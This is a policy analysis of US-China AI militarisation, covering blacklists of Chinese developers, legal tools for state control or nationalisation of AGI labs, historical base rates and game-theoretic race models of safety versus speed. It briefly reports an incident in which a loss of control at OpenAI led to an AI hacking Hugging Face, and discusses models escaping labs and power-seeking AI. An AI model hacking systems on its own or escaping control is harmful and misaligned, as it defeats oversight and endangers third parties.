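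The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives very short reasons for the designations. Alibaba's entry has two sentences, which state that it is "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC and that it contributes to military-civil fusion because it is affiliated with MIIT. Baidu's reasons are the same, and those for the electric carmaker NIO are almost the same. Tencent's entry is a single sentence about an indirect affiliation with the PLA. None of these entries mentions a contract, a product or a payment. By contrast, the Pentagon lists Geosun partly because it has a licence for military production.

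Any large technology company in China deals with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so affiliation with the ministry is weak evidence of what Alibaba does for the PLA. The Pentagon may have better evidence in classified files, since the law requires it to publish only the unclassified part of its list of Chinese military companies. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and ByteDance are not on the published list.

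Courts have begun to examine the Pentagon's reasons for listing companies. On 7 August 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the listing of the drug research company WuXi AppTec after finding all three of the Pentagon's grounds factually deficient (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Those grounds, like the ones for listing Alibaba, relied on indirect links to state bodies, so the ruling may help Alibaba. However, another judge had earlier upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI. According to the law firm White & Case, the Pentagon's reasoning in that case was imperfect in parts but had enough evidence behind it. DJI has since made some progress on appeal.

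Alibaba denies any military ties and argues in its lawsuit that the Pentagon's listing has no basis in fact or law and is driving away American backers. Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* reports that on 26 October the company won an injunction stopping the government from denying contracts to companies because they share lobbyists with Alibaba. Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* adds that the court wants to see the Pentagon's evidence before it rules on the listing itself. That review could give the public its first detailed account of the allegations against Alibaba.

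The Commerce Department restricts exports of American technology to organisations on its separate Entity List. It added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, saying the company's research was helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The department did not identify any military contract in its notice.

DeepSeek has so far stayed off the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The reported reason for listing DeepSeek was its support for military and intelligence operations (Morales, 2026, *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*). A company's absence from a list may therefore reflect trade diplomacy rather than a lack of evidence against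 it.

Some other American measures have little to do with the PLA and are not evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba builds anything for it. The Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products because Chinese authorities might gain access to American data, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary on the Entity List because of a risk that it would divert advanced chips. In Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, Alibaba denies that the subsidiary ever diverted any.

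### Where the Chinese developers stand on the five levels

The public evidence does not firmly place any of the leading Chinese developers on the scale.

| Developer | Main evidence | Level in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | PLA requests for its model, US claim of direct services | Unproven, 3 if the claim is true |
| Zhipu | On the Entity List for military research, which it disputes | Unproven |
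| Alibaba | On the Pentagon's list, denies military ties | Unproven |
| Tencent | On the Pentagon's list, seeks removal | Unproven |
| Baidu | On the Pentagon's list | Unproven |
| ByteDance, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Not on the Pentagon's list of June 2026 | No tie established |

On this evidence, the American developers look more militarised than the Chinese ones. That is partly because OpenAI and Google announce their Pentagon contracts, while a Chinese company with customers abroad has good reason to keep quiet about any ties to the PLA. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec warns in The Cipher Brief that China has models it doesn't release, so outsiders know little about what they can do or who uses them.

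### Whether Beijing can use its companies at will

Beijing has shown that it can make technology companies act against their commercial interests. The US Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but The Cipher Brief reports that Beijing quietly steered its main platforms away from these purchases to support Chinese chipmakers. In October 2026, Beijing also proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. If it adopts these restrictions, the state will help decide who may use those models, which is part of level 4 (state direction). Washington briefly exercised similar control when it restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models.

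Military work seems to depend more on persuasion. The Decoder reports that Beijing uses subsidies and tax incentives to encourage civilian companies to adapt their products for the armed forces. McFaul and colleagues write that a company that does well on a small public contract may be invited to bid for more profitable secret ones. Beijing would need these rewards less if it could simply order companies to do the work, though it might still offer them to get better work.

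The contracts that the PLA advertises are also too small to interest the largest developers. All the nontraditional vendors in the CSET study together won $100.8 million in two years, less than 0.1% of Alibaba's revenue in one year. Smaller companies have more to gain, but McFaul and colleagues find that they still face high barriers, especially in major weapons, where the state protects its own manufacturers from competition. Developers with foreign customers also risk losing them. If the US blacklisted MiniMax over military ties, for example, the company could lose some of the foreign customers who provide most of its revenue.

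Even a willing company couldn't give the PLA a new capability "tomorrow". The same Cipher Brief article acknowledges that armed forces take years to absorb AI and turn it into an advantage in battle. Short deadlines may get the PLA prototypes sooner, but it would still have to connect them to its weapons and train officers to use them.

Chips may be the tightest limit on the PLA, since it is still looking for restricted Nvidia chips. Beijing could order Alibaba or DeepSeek to give the PLA some of their computing power, and they would probably have to obey. But the companies could not use the same chips to train their next models, so Beijing would get military systems sooner while its developers fell further behind the American ones.

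## Whether state control and militarisation are inevitable

Washington has fewer ways than Beijing to order companies to work for the armed forces, and it has rarely tried to do so. Even if both governments can control AGI projects, anyone who calls state control inevitable must also show that the governments will choose it despite the drawbacks.

### Why a government might run the project itself

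The risk of theft is one of the main reasons Aschenbrenner expects an American government project by 2028. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that protecting a superintelligence from spies would take extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, secure workplaces and physical protection for the data centres. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, also want the US government to treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility. But the state can protect a company's secrets without choosing what it builds. American arms makers, for example, keep classified aircraft designs under government security rules and remain private companies.

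He also expects the project to need trillions of dollars for chips and power, and Congress to provide the money. So far, companies and their investors have paid. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.3% of American output in 1943–45, while the $650 billion that four large technology companies planned to spend in 2026 is roughly 2% of a year's output. Cost is a strong reason for state control only if the next step requires more money than investors will provide.

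Aschenbrenner's argument about command is harder to answer. He thinks a chief executive with sole control of a superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he doubts that a company's board would prevent it. He has more faith in courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders. However, a government project would put the superintelligence under a president's command. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

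He also thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Someone might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run for safety while China was catching up. He is confident that the government would handle this better than start-ups, but not that it would handle it well.

Aschenbrenner's examples of a frightening demonstration include an AI that hacks critical systems by itself. Something similar happened in 2026, when a loss of control at OpenAI led to a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the incident. An investigation falls far short of a government takeover, although a worse incident could still lead to one before 2028.

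### Why AGI may resemble electricity more than a bomb

Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts Aschenbrenner's premises that investment will grow enormously, that it will produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but he denies that a state takeover follows. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. Armed forces also need steel, explosives and computers, which they buy from industries that serve many other customers.

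His explanation is that a state can protect a weapon by keeping only the last few steps of production secret. A rival with plenty of electricity still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers. Tabarrok thinks AI could work the same way, and cites Aschenbrenner's own evidence. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a software engineering test, but 14% to 23% when it worked inside Devin, a program that let it act as an agent. If a model needs this much help to be useful, the Pentagon could buy it openly and keep its own data and tools secret.

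The argument weakens as models need less help. A model that finds serious software flaws by itself is already close to being a weapon, and a rival that stole its weights could also build its own tools around it. The government therefore has good reason to want the model protected. But Tabarrok's main point still holds, because protecting a model doesn't require the state to own or direct its developer.

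### Control without ownership

"Soft nationalisation" means that the state gains power over a company's decisions without owning it. *Soft Nationalization* argues that American companies lead in AI, that advanced AI will affect the balance of power, and that Washington wants to keep its military superiority. It concludes that, where national security is at stake, the government will exert more control over the companies. This outcome is more plausible than a full takeover, partly because "more control" can mean anything from a reporting rule to a veto.

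The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the likely steps toward state control. The government would first learn what companies are training and how their models perform. It could then restrict who may use the most dangerous models, or limit the release of their weights. Later it might create classified versions and direct computing power to its own work. Nationalisation would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

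The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington further:

- a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, for example in cyber or biology
- a major training run that officials learn about too late
- armed forces that can't operate without frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

The export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how quickly officials can act. Harris and Cho date them from 12 to 30 June 2026 in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but The Cairo Review notes that officials gave no evidence. It also finds that there was no settled procedure for deciding whether to release a model. A new federal framework followed, but the administration had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026) describes it as a de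 facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

The Cairo Review expects "state steering" to continue in China. Beijing can already influence companies through computing power, data rules, purchases and standards, so it has little need to seize them. A takeover might also drive away the engineers who make a laboratory valuable. Beijing would be more likely to consider a takeover if an indispensable company resisted guidance, or during a war over Taiwan. Even then, The Cairo Review expects Beijing to tighten licences and issue direct instructions before expropriating a company.

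### What American law could compel

The Defense Production Act is the government's most flexible legal tool. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general means of economic intervention. The Act's best-known power normally requires companies to accept government orders for national defence and fill them before others. The government can also use the Act to collect information. In January 2024, the Biden administration was preparing to use it to make AI developers report their safety tests, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024).

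Lawyers are less sure that the Act could force a developer to change a model. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that this depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities help both sides. Under the regulations, a company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. So the government would have a better case for demanding an existing model than for making a company train a new one without safeguards. It is less clear whether a company's ban on using its model in autonomous weapons counts as a term of sale.

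The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act but did not use it, so no court has had to decide. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) describe the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress did not pass the Act to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

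Officials may find the threat of an order useful even where the Act gives them no direct power. When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Pentagon leaders discussed using the Act to press the board to reinstate him, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. The Act doesn't let a president appoint a chief executive, but the government could have made Nvidia shift production to military projects. The board brought Huang back on 23 November. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* adds that a Pentagon official denied the discussions took place, and that the board reportedly did not see the discussions as a threat.

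Section 708 of the Act could help if the leading laboratories agree to join forces, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario. It reduces the risk of antitrust lawsuits when competitors make a voluntary national defence agreement that the president initiates. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the attorney general must first find the agreement necessary and rule out less restrictive alternatives. Trump has authorised such agreements for munitions and nuclear energy. But the government can't use the section to force an unwilling company to join.

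Classification gives the US government less power over private AI research than over nuclear weapons research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it. No similar law covers AI. Under the general rules, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, including work done under its contracts. They can also impose secrecy on a patent application, but a developer can avoid this by keeping its method a trade secret.

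Procurement is the simplest tool, since the Pentagon can pay suppliers that accept its terms and exclude those that refuse, as it did with Anthropic. Export controls reach further because they can cut a company off from its foreign customers. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael is willing to use them against companies that don't work with the government.

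Seizing a company would be much harder. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. In 1953, Congress let the Defense Production Act's original power to requisition property lapse. Congress could pass a new law allowing seizure, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay fair compensation.

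Even a lawful seizure might not give the state a working laboratory. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard points to tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down. The government could take the weights and the data centres, but it could not force the researchers to stay and build the next model.

### Who argued for nationalisation in 2026

Nationalisation became a mainstream political subject in June. On 2 June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights and board seats. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government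 stake earlier, but in March he had said that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism.

Opposition came from several directions. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up the fusion of companies and government and could end in Chinese-style social control. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told other technology leaders that people who wanted to nationalise their companies had the momentum. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for political control. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting government stakes after years of complaining about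 socialism.

The strongest proposals for public ownership had civilian aims. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the companies' research arms into national laboratories and running their data centres like public utilities. They want the laboratories to make AI useful to the public instead of pursuing AGI, so their plan would end two of the leading AGI projects. It applies only if the companies fail financially, which looks less likely for Anthropic since its large stock market debut in November.

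In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalising the companies without waiting for a failure. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own, and he objects to its growing place in the security state. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he says he doesn't want to rescue the owners. Confiscating the companies without compensation would run into the constitutional limit on seizures.

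Public ownership could still make military use easier. A government laboratory could not take the Pentagon to court as Anthropic did, and a later president could give it new orders. Some politicians therefore want to stop the technology rather than change who owns it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI* reports that Altman named two acceptable outcomes in a memo to his staff, an independent global authority and a joint global laboratory. Neither outcome would put AGI under one country's armed forces.

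### How often Washington has controlled new technologies

A base-rate study posted on an online forum covers 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus, drawn mostly from a list compiled by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways. Each innovation had very broad uses, was an ambitious goal that scientists deliberately pursued, or had both civilian and military uses.

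The study counts the US government as having controlled an innovation if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. A joint venture with companies can qualify, but ordinary regulation doesn't. By this measure, the government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 innovations, with shared control counted as a fraction.

| Innovations | Number | Share under US government control |
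|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 35% |
| In other years | 12 | 19% |
| Cost above $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 38% |
| Lower cost | 19.5 | 24% |

AGI is expensive and the United States and China are rivals, so the higher rates may be more relevant. But the figure for costly projects comes from three of eight cases, and would have been 25% or 50% if the author had classified one case differently. The author gives costly projects three times the weight of the others and gets an overall rate of 31%, which is meant only as a rough guide.

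Readers objected to some of the classifications. The study counts the aeroplane as free of government control because the Wright brothers worked independently, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman built aircraft for the government in the Second World War. It also scores the decoding of the human genome as zero government control, although the government started the project and provided most of the money. If both counted as fully controlled, the overall rate of government control would rise from 28% to 35%. One reader added that if control is judged by the first inventors, AI already counts as free of it, because the researchers who invented neural networks had little government involvement. The author replied that the labels are approximate and that nobody knows which stage of AGI development will matter most.

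The 28% describes technologies, not companies, but some simple arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the United States had five AGI projects and that each had a 28% chance of a government takeover, independently of the others. The chance of at least one takeover would be

1 − 0.72^5 ≈ 0.81,

and the chance that the government took over all five would be

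0.28^5 ≈ 0.002.

On these assumptions, the government is likely to take control of at least one project, but it is almost impossible that it would control all five. But the independence assumption is unrealistic, because the same president, Congress and courts would decide all five cases. A crisis that led Washington to take over OpenAI would also give it a reason to take over Google's project. If the government made one decision for all five, the chance of at least one takeover would fall to 28%, and the chance of all five would rise to 28%. Alternatively, it might take over only one project because it needed no others.

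None of these figures is a probability of militarisation, which can occur separately from state control. The US government directed the Apollo programme, whose main purpose was to land people on the Moon. A government project can also move from military to civilian use. In the First World War, Washington began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make nitrates for explosives. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* recounts how Congress later rejected Henry Ford's bid for the site and the Tennessee Valley Authority then expanded public control of electricity in the region. By contrast, the Pentagon used Claude in a war without controlling Anthropic.

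### How five technologies developed

| Technology | Role of the American state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Directed and paid for the whole project | The state kept the weapons, companies built civilian reactors |
| Space launch | Built missiles and ran a civilian space agency | Companies sell launches to civilian and military customers |
| Internet | Funded the early network | Companies took over most of it |
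| Commercial encryption | Tried to restrict it | Strong encryption spread worldwide |
| Biotechnology | Funded research and gave up biological weapons | A large civilian industry |

The atomic bomb is the strongest precedent for the claim that state control is inevitable. It had no civilian customers, and only a government would pay for the uranium and plutonium plants. Even today, as Aschenbrenner points out, private companies may make components but can't possess a finished nuclear weapon. He admits that his proposal would leave far more in private hands. Frontier AI already has millions of paying customers, so a government takeover would disrupt a large industry as well as a weapons programme.

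Space launch and the internet both began with military money but developed differently, so early military funding was a poor guide to who would control the technology later. Many early space rockets were converted missiles, and the Pentagon remains an important customer for the companies that launch satellites today. The Pentagon's research agency also funded the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but the armed forces moved to a separate network in 1983, and by 1995 companies had taken over the main civilian connections.

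A government can consider a technology important and still fail to control it, as the United States did with encryption. For years American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while giving the authorities a way to decode them. Few people wanted it, foreign programmers could write their own encryption software, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of its export limits. Published model weights are similarly hard to control because anyone can copy them.

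Biotechnology provides the clearest evidence that militarisation is not inevitable. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, during the Cold War. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Nixon could give up biological weapons more easily because the United States had nuclear weapons and his advisers doubted their military value. A president who thought AGI could defeat the American nuclear deterrent would find restraint much harder.

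Training a frontier model, like building nuclear weapons, takes physical resources that a government can find and control, in this case chips and data centres. But the finished model is a file that people can steal or publish, as they can with encryption software. American policy in 2026 looks most like the arrangement for space launch, in which private companies develop the technology and the state buys it, restricts exports and demands special access. This allows extensive military use without a government takeover. A severe attack or a sudden Chinese breakthrough could still persuade Congress to go further, so state control is a serious possibility, though nothing in the record makes it inevitable.

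## What makes the competition a race, and what racing does to safety

The fourth premise of the argument for militarisation is that rivalry prevents Washington and Beijing from leaving AGI to private companies, even if they otherwise could. Whether that is true depends on what they are competing for and how dangerous the competition is for the winner.

### Five competitions, one possible finish line

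A race is a competition in which at least two sides are trying to reach the same goal first and believe that coming second would be very bad for them. Ordinary rivalry has no end point. Two countries can compete for economic growth for a century without either winning, which is why *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says there is no GDP race. The paper counts a state as racing to AGI only if the aim of getting there first drives most of its decisions about frontier AI. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. American policy only partly fits this definition, and Rendall and colleagues take the approval of H200 sales to China as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently.

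Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of RAND divide the contest into five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. The table follows their account, except for the last column, which applies the definition above.

| Race | What it involves | Finish line |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Building AGI first | Possibly, but no agreed test exists |
| National security | Putting AI to use in armed forces and intelligence agencies | None |
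| Economy | Spreading AI through industry and coping with lost jobs | None |
| Global technology | Getting other countries to use one's chips, models and standards | None, only market share |
| "Race to the bottom" | Cutting corners on safety to keep up | A disaster for both |

Kahl and Mitre think the United States may have a narrow lead in the first race and a much weaker position in the others. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has "dark factories" that run day and night without workers. A policy can also help the United States in one race and hurt it in another. The H200 sales, for example, may help it in global technology but hurt it in innovation.

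The fourth premise is easiest to defend for the second race. An army that ignored AI would fight without tools that its rival has, and neither the Pentagon nor the PLA is considering that. But this race requires only that armed forces buy or adapt good models, so a government could decide not to race for AGI and still buy AI for its soldiers.

### How defensive steps can start a race

The security dilemma explains how two countries could end up racing even if neither wanted to attack the other. Suppose Washington pays for a guarded data centre to train models that find flaws in American power grids and military networks so they can be defended. A model that finds flaws in American software can also find them in Chinese software. Beijing can see the building by satellite but can't see what its chips are doing, so it prepares for the worst and builds its own data centre. American analysts then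 cite the Chinese building as evidence of a race and ask Congress for a bigger one, and both countries end up spending more without becoming safer.

AI makes the dilemma worse than missiles did in at least one respect. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes and missiles, is not easy to count, and that tests of a model's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Each side therefore has to guess how far ahead the other is, and a cautious planner will guess high.

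Public statements can save a rival from having to guess at intentions. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that Dario Amodei has argued for using AI to achieve military superiority and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to worry about American AI, whatever the Pentagon was planning. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing to AGI now, it may start because Americans keep saying that it is.

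The dilemma exists only if both governments mainly want to be safe. If one of them wants to dominate the other, its rival's restraint makes that easier. Katzke and Futerman assume that both want safety, partly because Americans who favour racing usually present it as self-defence.

### A model of the trade between safety and speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes how a race could make every team less careful even though no team wants a disaster. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

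A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will therefore take the gamble if

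s − D > s(1 − e), which means s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = D/e,

or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, so *D* = 0.2 is a lead worth a fifth of that. For this lead the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
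| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

Nobody can measure enmity or capability in these units, so the percentages are not forecasts. The formula is more useful for comparing policies, because it shows that safety depends on the lead divided by the enmity. If chip controls doubled both the American lead, from 0.2 to 0.4, and enmity, from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 60%.

How careful the leading team can be depends on its lead over the second team, whichever country that team comes from. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, so a slowdown in China would do little to let it be more careful. However, Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between every pair of teams, and an American company may well mind losing to a Chinese company more than losing to another American one.

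### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when the teams know less about each other. The figures below come from their formulas, with enmity set to 1 and each team's capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
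| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous here because a team can judge when cutting corners would help it win. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks only if they are weak, and weak teams seldom win. When teams know each other's capabilities, even a very capable leader will take risks if a rival is close behind. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

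More teams usually mean more risk, although the opposite can happen when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams, and also building trust to reduce enmity. Aschenbrenner's single American project would be such a merger. It would end the contest between American laboratories, but Beijing might see it as a much greater threat than several competing companies.

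In this model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, a state's chance of beating one rival is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in scores and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 77% chance if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the chance approaches 100%, as in the earlier model.

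Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. They also qualify the earlier warning about information, since states that learn about each other may discover either that they are close and cut corners, or that they are far apart and compete less hard. The first effect is larger only in highly decisive races. In an example with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. A state that doesn't know even its own capability is still never more dangerous than one that does.

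They also consider races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then cares less about its own precautions, because they only partly protect it. This probably describes AI better than a race in which only the winner can do harm, because a dangerous model could escape from the second-best laboratory as easily as from the best.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples include the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which showed publicly that the United States was slightly behind. It hurried its own programme and launched a satellite less than four months later. Khrushchev also boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the Americans, who couldn't check this, built quickly in case it was true. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers chose these cases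 to illustrate the mechanism, and the cases are better evidence that governments sped up than that they became careless.

A bigger lead may make the race more dangerous if the rivals hate each other. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up. But between bitter rivals, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a larger gap increases the risk. China might deploy an untested system if it was far behind and believed that losing would be ruinous. In that case, policies that widen the American lead would make the world more dangerous.

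### Whether holding back is a losing move

People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this view, which they argue against, with the payoffs in the middle column below. The right-hand column halves every payoff that involves racing, as if racing brought a 50% chance of a disaster with a payoff of 0.

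| Outcome for one country | No disaster risk | 50% disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, a country gains by racing even if it is sure that its rival will hold back. In the right-hand column, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, it would rather hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above 50%.

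With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma disappears once the risk of disaster passes 25%, because racing alone is then worth less than 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so 25% is not a guide to policy. But the example shows how two people who reason in the same way can recommend opposite policies if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 50%.

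Katzke and Futerman argue, without estimating the risk, that it must be high if the case for racing is right. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it. It would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to make it safe. Even if the American government kept control, whoever commanded the AI would have enormous power over Congress, the courts and voters. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

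This is a strong reply to people who expect superintelligence to bring world domination. It is weaker against those who expect AGI to bring a large but ordinary advantage, because that kind of AGI might be worth having and still be fairly easy to control.

Even in a trust dilemma, the US and China would each need a reason to trust the other. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to stand apart from the rest of the economy, which would make it easier to inspect. That expectation fits poorly with 2026, when the companies closest to AGI sell their models to millions of customers. Inspectors could probably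 find a very large data centre, but they would have much more trouble telling whether its chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train the next model.

### The case for racing and three dangers

Someone can believe that a race is dangerous and still favour racing. If China will build AGI as fast as it can whatever the United States does, American restraint won't remove the danger of a disaster, but it will make a Chinese victory more likely. An authoritarian government with a decisive advantage might then hold power permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that each side can influence the other's actions.

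Aschenbrenner adds that a "healthy lead" would make AI safer, because the United States could spend part of it on extra safety work at the most dangerous moment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The formula *s* = *D*/*e* supports the point about safety work. Some researchers also think that safety work depends on progress at the frontier, since they need advanced models to study and may need them as research assistants. If so, slowing down would delay safety solutions as well as the danger. AGI could also cure diseases and make people much richer, benefits which a delay would postpone.

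Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing, the first of which is that the United States could lose. At most one country can win, and by racing openly Washington may push Beijing into an effort it would not otherwise have made. The American lead makes this danger seem the least urgent of the three for now, although theft of a model could change that quickly.

The second danger is war. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of weapons and give leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A nuclear state falling behind might even let AI control the launch of its missiles. Because AI is hard to measure, both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. A government might also attack a rival's project before it succeeds.

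The third is loss of control over the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues argue that it is faster and easier to develop AGI without making it safe, so a race rewards developers who skip that work. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on safety. The least cautious developer may decide for everyone, because others can't undo the release of a dangerous system. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. These researchers are experts on AI but have no record of predicting events like this.

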